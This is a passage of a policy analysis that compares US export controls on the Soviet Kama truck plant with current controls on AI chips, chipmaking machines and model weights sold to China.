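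According to OTA, exporters returned more than 1,000 licences. Commerce cancelled over 500 of them without review because they had expired or the goods had already shipped. Of the roughly 476 it reviewed, it reinstated 281, revoked 120, and cancelled or dropped the rest. The rules for new licences were stricter. Washington would no longer ask CoCom for exceptions to sell embargoed goods, apart from a few humanitarian and security cases. The allies adopted the same policy at Washington's request.

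The Carter administration used its foreign policy powers, not its national security powers, to add a control for Kama on parts and components for truck-engine assembly lines. Under the 1979 Act, a national security control had to target exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, while a foreign policy control had only to further American foreign policy significantly. The administration therefore did not need to prove that truck engines were militarily important or that Moscow had broken a licence. It argued that an American company should not supply a factory whose vehicles were being used in the invasion. Deane Hinton, an assistant secretary of state, told the March hearing about the trucks in Afghanistan: "we don't like it; and we have acted".

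President Reagan lifted the grain embargo in April 1981 but kept the controls on Kama. His administration extended them to more equipment, to technical data and to exports for the Likhachev works in Moscow. The CIA gives 1981 as the date of the full embargo on Kama, which covered new equipment and spare parts, and attributes it to Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. After the Polish government declared martial law that December, Washington stopped all export licensing for the Soviet Union for nearly eleven months.

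Relations had begun to cool before the invasion. In 1978 Carter had put controls on some oil and gas equipment over the Soviet treatment of dissidents. But another GAO case suggests how much the invasion itself changed official judgment. In mid-1978 Commerce licensed an American company to give the Soviets the technology for making and applying advanced metal coatings. The Defense Department had first recommended refusal because the coatings could improve military jet engines, but it narrowed its objections and eventually agreed. In January 1980 the department asked for the licences to be revoked, saying the Soviets would in all likelihood use the technology in military engines. GAO found that the government had essentially the same information both times.

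After the invasion, officials could connect Kama's trucks with a particular war. But they had already known about the trucks' military use for about two years and had continued to license sales.

### What the embargo did

The new controls mainly blocked the sale of an engine assembly line under an $8 million contract with Ingersoll-Rand, which had supplied Kama's original line. The Reagan administration told Congress that the denial had "greatly delayed Soviet expansion of engine production" and had probably made the Soviets give up a substantial number of trucks. It thought losing the sale had done the company little harm.

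Ingersoll-Rand's executives gave the Senate a different account, which OTA summarises. The Soviets had ordered replacement equipment from Comau, a division of Fiat. Ingersoll-Rand could find no other use for its line and recovered only part of the loss from its political risk insurance. Insurers then refused to cover its proposed sales of automotive equipment to the Soviet Union and East Germany. The company gave up deals worth $60 million, more than seven times the value of the blocked contract, and several hundred workers and contractors lost their jobs.

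Both the administration and the company had a stake in how the embargo's effect on Moscow was judged. In a classified 1985 report, the CIA came closer to the company's view. It concluded that the embargo had caused short-term disruptions and delayed some production, but that the Soviets had generally obtained what they needed from Western Europe or Japan, or made it themselves. It also reported that they had bought an engine line from Fiat. Parts for the foundry's IBM computer were readily available in Western Europe. When an American supplier stopped selling spares for the foundry's blasting machines, the Soviets arranged to buy them from West European firms. Managers also took parts from imported computers that the plant was not using.

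The CIA estimated that Kama's truck production kept rising, from 75,000 in 1981 to 85,000 in 1982, 95,000 in 1983 and 105,000 in 1984. Engine output reached about 150,000 in 1984, well above the 115,000 a year that the first-stage line could make but far below the planned 250,000. The embargo may account for part of that shortfall. However, the CIA blamed the plant's slow growth on ordinary Soviet problems such as construction lags, supply shortages and poorly trained workers, and it did not estimate how many more trucks Kama would have made without the embargo.

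The embargo is good evidence that spare parts and engine lines were available outside the United States in the early 1980s. Defenders of controls could reply that delay was the purpose. Ellen Frost, a Defense Department official quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Trade with Moscow*, spoke of gaining "precious lead time". OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), published a month before the invasion, describes a similar view: a communist country could eventually get anything it wanted badly enough, but controls worked if they made this slower or more expensive. By that standard the Kama embargo had a small success. But lead time is most valuable when two sides are racing to field better weapons, and Kama made general-purpose trucks.

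An embargo that the allies had joined would have hurt Moscow more, since Fiat could not then have replaced the engine line. Hinton did not expect the allies to agree, because they were unlikely to see trucks as central to Soviet military strength. A larger dispute in 1982 suggests that they were also unlikely to give up orders from a truck factory. The Reagan administration tried to stop foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from selling the Soviet Union oil and gas equipment, much of it for a pipeline to Western Europe. Allied governments would not give up the pipeline, firms in France, Britain, Italy and West Germany defied the order, and Reagan lifted it in November. Europeans also complained that Washington had resumed its own grain sales while asking them to give up sales of machinery.

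The argument for an earlier refusal is stronger. By about 1980 the first stage was complete, with a truck line, an engine line and all its major components, so the embargo affected spare parts and expansion. A refusal in 1971 would have affected the foundries and the original engine line. Even an American refusal alone would probably have delayed Kama more than the embargo did.

Officials in the early 1970s had also accepted some claims of foreign availability on limited evidence. In 1972 Commerce licensed five milling machines for Kama, three of them numerically controlled. They were the first items on the CoCom list that it approved for the plant. GAO found that officials had relied on information from the applicant and a technical review. They had not visited foreign makers or independently consulted other machine-tool producers.

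Timing mattered even more for know-how, as Bucy's task force had argued. When the government suspended the coating company's licences in January 1980, the company had already handed over all the technical data, although most of the related production equipment was still in the United States and the training was only partly complete.

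## What the case implies for exports of AI chips and models

Kama rarely comes up in the argument over selling AI chips to China. The clearest exception is *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a September 2025 paper by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, which compares today's controls with CoCom and uses the plant as an example of how controls spread. American officials had regarded Kama's machinery as ordinary industrial equipment, but politicians began to treat it as strategic after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Lind and Mastanduno expect a serious crisis with China to have the same effect. They cite a small crisis in 2023, when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States and Washington added six Chinese aerospace firms to the Entity List, its list of foreign buyers for whom exporters need a licence.

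So the two scholars use Kama as a warning against letting controls grow, almost the reverse of its use in the 1980s. They do not oppose controls altogether. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Mastanduno said controls were worth the effort if the list of controlled items stayed short. He also thought a Chinese move against Taiwan would create pressure to deny China almost everything.

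A milder version of this happened in August 2022, when China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit. That month the US government told Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, that it would need licences to export its two best chips. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a former official said the crisis had created an "enabling environment" for steps already well under way. As with Kama, officials were already concerned, and the crisis made it easier for them to act.

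Few if any other writers on AI chips seem to name the plant. Those who want a Cold War comparison usually choose something more obviously military. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, told a House panel that selling China advanced chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Carlyn Beccia's *What Fool Will Sell Us His Secrets?* (2026) begins with Britain's sale of jet engines to Stalin. Kama is useful as a precedent because most buyers of its trucks were civilians, a difficulty these comparisons leave out.

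In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Oskar Galeev and Girish Sastry draw lessons from CoCom as a whole and do not mention Kama. They think CoCom broadly worked but that its members could not track goods after they left the factory. They want closer allied enforcement and better ways of tracing chips. Most of their cases involve smuggled computers and machine tools, so those cases are relevant to chips exported without permission, whereas the American government had approved the sales to Kama.

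### American rules at the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, has repeatedly changed course on chips for China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the Biden administration's limits. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 and allowed it again by August, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. In December it said it would approve the H200, which Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, called the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China.

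The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had presumed that they would refuse such licences. They now judge each application separately if the chip falls below set limits on processing power and memory speed. The main conditions are:

- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
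- Exports may not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country.
- The sale must comply with existing bans on military users and uses.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and block unauthorized remote users.

The chip rule is much stricter than the Kama licences, which had no end-use condition on the trucks. But the laboratory test confirms only what a chip can do. Officials depend heavily on the buyer's own screening to learn who uses the chip afterwards, much as they depended on monthly reports from a Kama representative about the foundry computer. The cap on shipments is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone's promise about use.

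China may not want the chips on these terms. The day after BIS published the rule, Chinese customs officers reportedly received orders to keep the chips out, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own*.

In November 2026 BIS tightened controls on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting these chips in other countries' data centers, which the limits on physical sales did not prevent (Katie McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The change came within days of a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspected of supplying such access. Grace Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the change the first policy response to the scandal.

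According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" equals about 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

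The tightening had exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended a 2025 rule that extended controls to affiliates of listed companies, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. H200 licences also remained in place. In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treated withdrawing them as a step a stricter administration might still take.

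Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, briefly had their own export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced it in the last days of the Biden administration. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and whose developers keep the weights private (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control category for weights.

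### What is known of Chinese military use

The best evidence of Chinese military use concerns chips rather than models. Lind and Mastanduno cite a New York Times investigation which found that more than a dozen state-affiliated organizations had bought restricted chips. Some were under American sanctions for helping to modernize China's armed forces. They add that the Chinese military has used such chips in modeling related to nuclear weapons and stealth technology. They also cite a Wall Street Journal review of research papers from the Academy of Engineering Physics, a state nuclear weapons laboratory, which found that the academy had obtained Intel and Nvidia chips, including types sold on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

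This is good evidence that the Chinese military uses American chips, but it gives little idea of how many. Larger figures usually mix military and commercial buyers. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, says that "Chinese business rivals and the Chinese military" have $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips, so that sum cannot be used as an estimate of the military's share.

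Military use of AI chips is harder to track than military use of Kama trucks. CIA analysts could see the trucks from overhead, though they could still only estimate the army's share. Chips are small enough to fit in a shoebox, and a military institute can use them without importing any by renting access to chips abroad.

### Three exports compared

Chipmaking machines, AI chips and model weights differ from one another in most of the ways that mattered at Kama.

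| | Kama's machinery | Chipmaking machines | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product or means of production? | Means of production | Means of production | A product used to make models | A product that can help in making others |
| Can outsiders count military use? | Partly, from overhead images | Rarely | Rarely, least of all when rented | No |
| Who else can supply it? | West European and Japanese firms | A few firms, mostly in allied countries | Huawei, with weaker chips | Chinese developers |
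| How well does the buyer absorb it? | Slowly, with many breakdowns | Well | Well | Well |
| Can the seller cut off support? | Yes, with little effect at Kama | Yes, through servicing and updates | Only new sales and rented access | No |

**Chipmaking machines** resemble the truck plant most closely. A lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, can make chips for years, and a licence for the machine does little to control who gets them. Refusing a licence is also most effective early, before the buyer has equipped its factories.

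Washington has more control over other suppliers now than it had at Kama. When the United States blocked an engine line, the Soviets bought one from Fiat. The firms best placed to replace American suppliers today are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Washington has legal power over much of what they sell. American rules cover advanced lithography machines made anywhere if they contain any American technology. Washington has also pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop the two companies from servicing machines in China. Losing the manufacturer's engineers should hurt a chip factory more than losing American spare parts hurt Kama, because the Soviets could buy many parts in Western Europe.

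Yet the controls came in stages. Washington announced its restrictions before its partners did, and Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile older lithography machines. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could not buy ASML's most advanced machines but made 7- and 5-nanometer chips on older ones, with fewer usable chips per batch. Kama's operators, by contrast, struggled to run their imported forges.

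**AI chips** are partly like the trucks and partly like the machines that made them. Like a truck, a chip cannot make more of its kind, but its owner can use it to train and run models. Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. One expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno thought a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's weaker H800s to match 1,000 H100s. Using more chips costs more and takes more electricity, so without a limit on quantity, a limit on performance raises buyers' costs but does not cap their total computing power.

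Foreign availability has become partly a result of American policy. In 1971 Peterson could tell Nixon that the Soviets would build their plant with or without American help. In Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that chips from Huawei, the main alternative to Nvidia in China, were "lousy" because of export controls. The first Trump administration had stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. If Allen is right, officials who cite Huawei's progress as a reason to sell Nvidia chips should first ask whether the controls on machines and manufacturing still work.

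Renting out chips through the cloud gives Washington more control than selling them, because a cloud company can end a rental but a seller cannot take back chips it has delivered. This holds only if the data center's owner knows its customers and obeys American law. The Chip Security Act, a bill that AI Central dates to March 2026, proposed building tracking technology into exported chips. Tracking could show that a chip had moved to another country, but not whether it was being used to train a model for a bank or for the air force.

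**Model weights** fit the analogy least. They are a computer file, and anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost, adapt the model and run it without the developer's help, so there are no spare parts to withhold. The nearest Cold War parallel is the metal-coating technology, because the Soviets already had the data when Washington suspended the licences. The Bucy report doubted that know-how could be controlled after a sale, and that concern applies more strongly to weights, though they are not quite know-how in the report's sense because they let the holder use a model without providing the knowledge to build the next one.

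A licence can therefore matter only before the weights leave the developer. The 2025 control did not cover models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. For private models the main danger is theft, which a licence requirement does not prevent. Good security at the developer probably does more to protect the weights than an export rule could. China also has capable developers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that experts compared with OpenAI's, after training it on fewer and less advanced chips.

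### Would selling arm China?

Supporters of strict controls point to military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping has made it a priority, and Chinese companies must also comply with the Communist Party's demands for information. Supporters argue that a promise of civilian use therefore offers little assurance, since the army can get the technology from the buyer. Marco Rubio, then a senator, cited the policy when he called for officials to refuse by default licences to export critical technology to anyone in China.

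The Kama case lends this argument some support. The Soviet army became a large regular customer of the plant without Moscow having to break a promise. American officials should assume the Chinese military will have at least as much access.

But the argument has no obvious limit. Lind and Mastanduno quote Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, who reasoned that trade helps China's economy, which pays for its military, and concluded, "We’ve got to stop everything going to China." That reasoning would rule out almost any export, including the grain that Reagan kept selling to Moscow.

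If the United States refuses to export chips, China's military may still get its share before civilian users do, as Gustafson thought the Soviet military did. A Chinese weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than a company training a leading AI model, and can buy some of them on a shopping site. Chip controls are therefore a poor way to keep American hardware out of the laboratory, but they are better at limiting China's total computing power.

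The value of that limit depends on how one expects AI to develop. Rhodium describes a camp, including the AI company Anthropic, that expects AI systems to take over much of the work of building their successors, perhaps within months. If the leader in that process gains a decisive advantage, even a short delay for China could matter a great deal. Delaying a truck plant by a few years offered no comparable benefit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others expect a more ordinary course of development, in which the same delay would be worth much less.

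### Would refusing speed up substitution?

Opponents of strict controls, such as Rakesh Kumar (2025) in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, argue that controls have only pushed China to build its own AI hardware. The Soviets did much the same after Washington refused them machinery for making a truck engine in 1961.

The timing of Chinese policy weakens this argument. Mishel Kondi, an analyst who spoke to Tom's Hardware, pointed out that Beijing announced its Made in China 2025 program in 2015, before the chip controls. Jianli Yang (2025) concludes that China will seek self-reliance whatever Washington does, and that the United States should therefore sell it no chips. However, a government that already wants self-reliance can still spend more on it once foreign supplies become uncertain. Repeated American reversals may be the worst policy in this respect, because they give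 Chinese firms a reason to prepare for a cutoff and chips to use in the meantime.

Rhodium's projections compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total that Chinese firms can use, at home or abroad.

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser policy, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
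| Strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in every column. But if the critics are right that refusing to sell makes Chinese output grow fast, the US lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 with or without sales, and controls would only widen it in the years before then. Those who expect a decisive breakthrough in AI soon would still favor controls, while others might prefer the revenue from sales.

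Huang has also argued that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips, which persuaded President Trump to allow sales of the H20, according to Phenomenal World (2025). The Kama case gives reason to doubt this argument, because the embargo gave Washington little leverage over the plant even though it relied on American equipment. Dependence gives leverage only while the buyer has no good alternative, and China is working hard to develop one.

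Supporters and critics of controls also both point to China's skill at absorbing foreign technology. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy, more than CoCom, held Soviet technology back. Chinese firms, by contrast, face real competition and sell to the world, and they came to dominate solar panels and electric-vehicle batteries after starting with much foreign technology. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that controls on such a country will leak and may even spur it to innovate. A supporter of controls can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts, because a capable buyer learns more from every machine it gets. Gustafson had seen the same tension with Soviet truck makers. On balance, this favors concentrating controls on chipmaking machines, where a Chinese buyer has the most to learn and the fewest other suppliers.

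That policy depends on the allies who make many of the machines, and their interests differ from Washington's more than they did in CoCom. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about 10 percent of members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals that their industries need. Washington has already given Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC waivers for their factories in China. Mastanduno reports that allies also resented that Washington asked them to restrict their sales and then, in a 2025 bargain, loosened its own controls in exchange for minerals and soybean orders. Europeans made a similar complaint about American grain sales in 1982.
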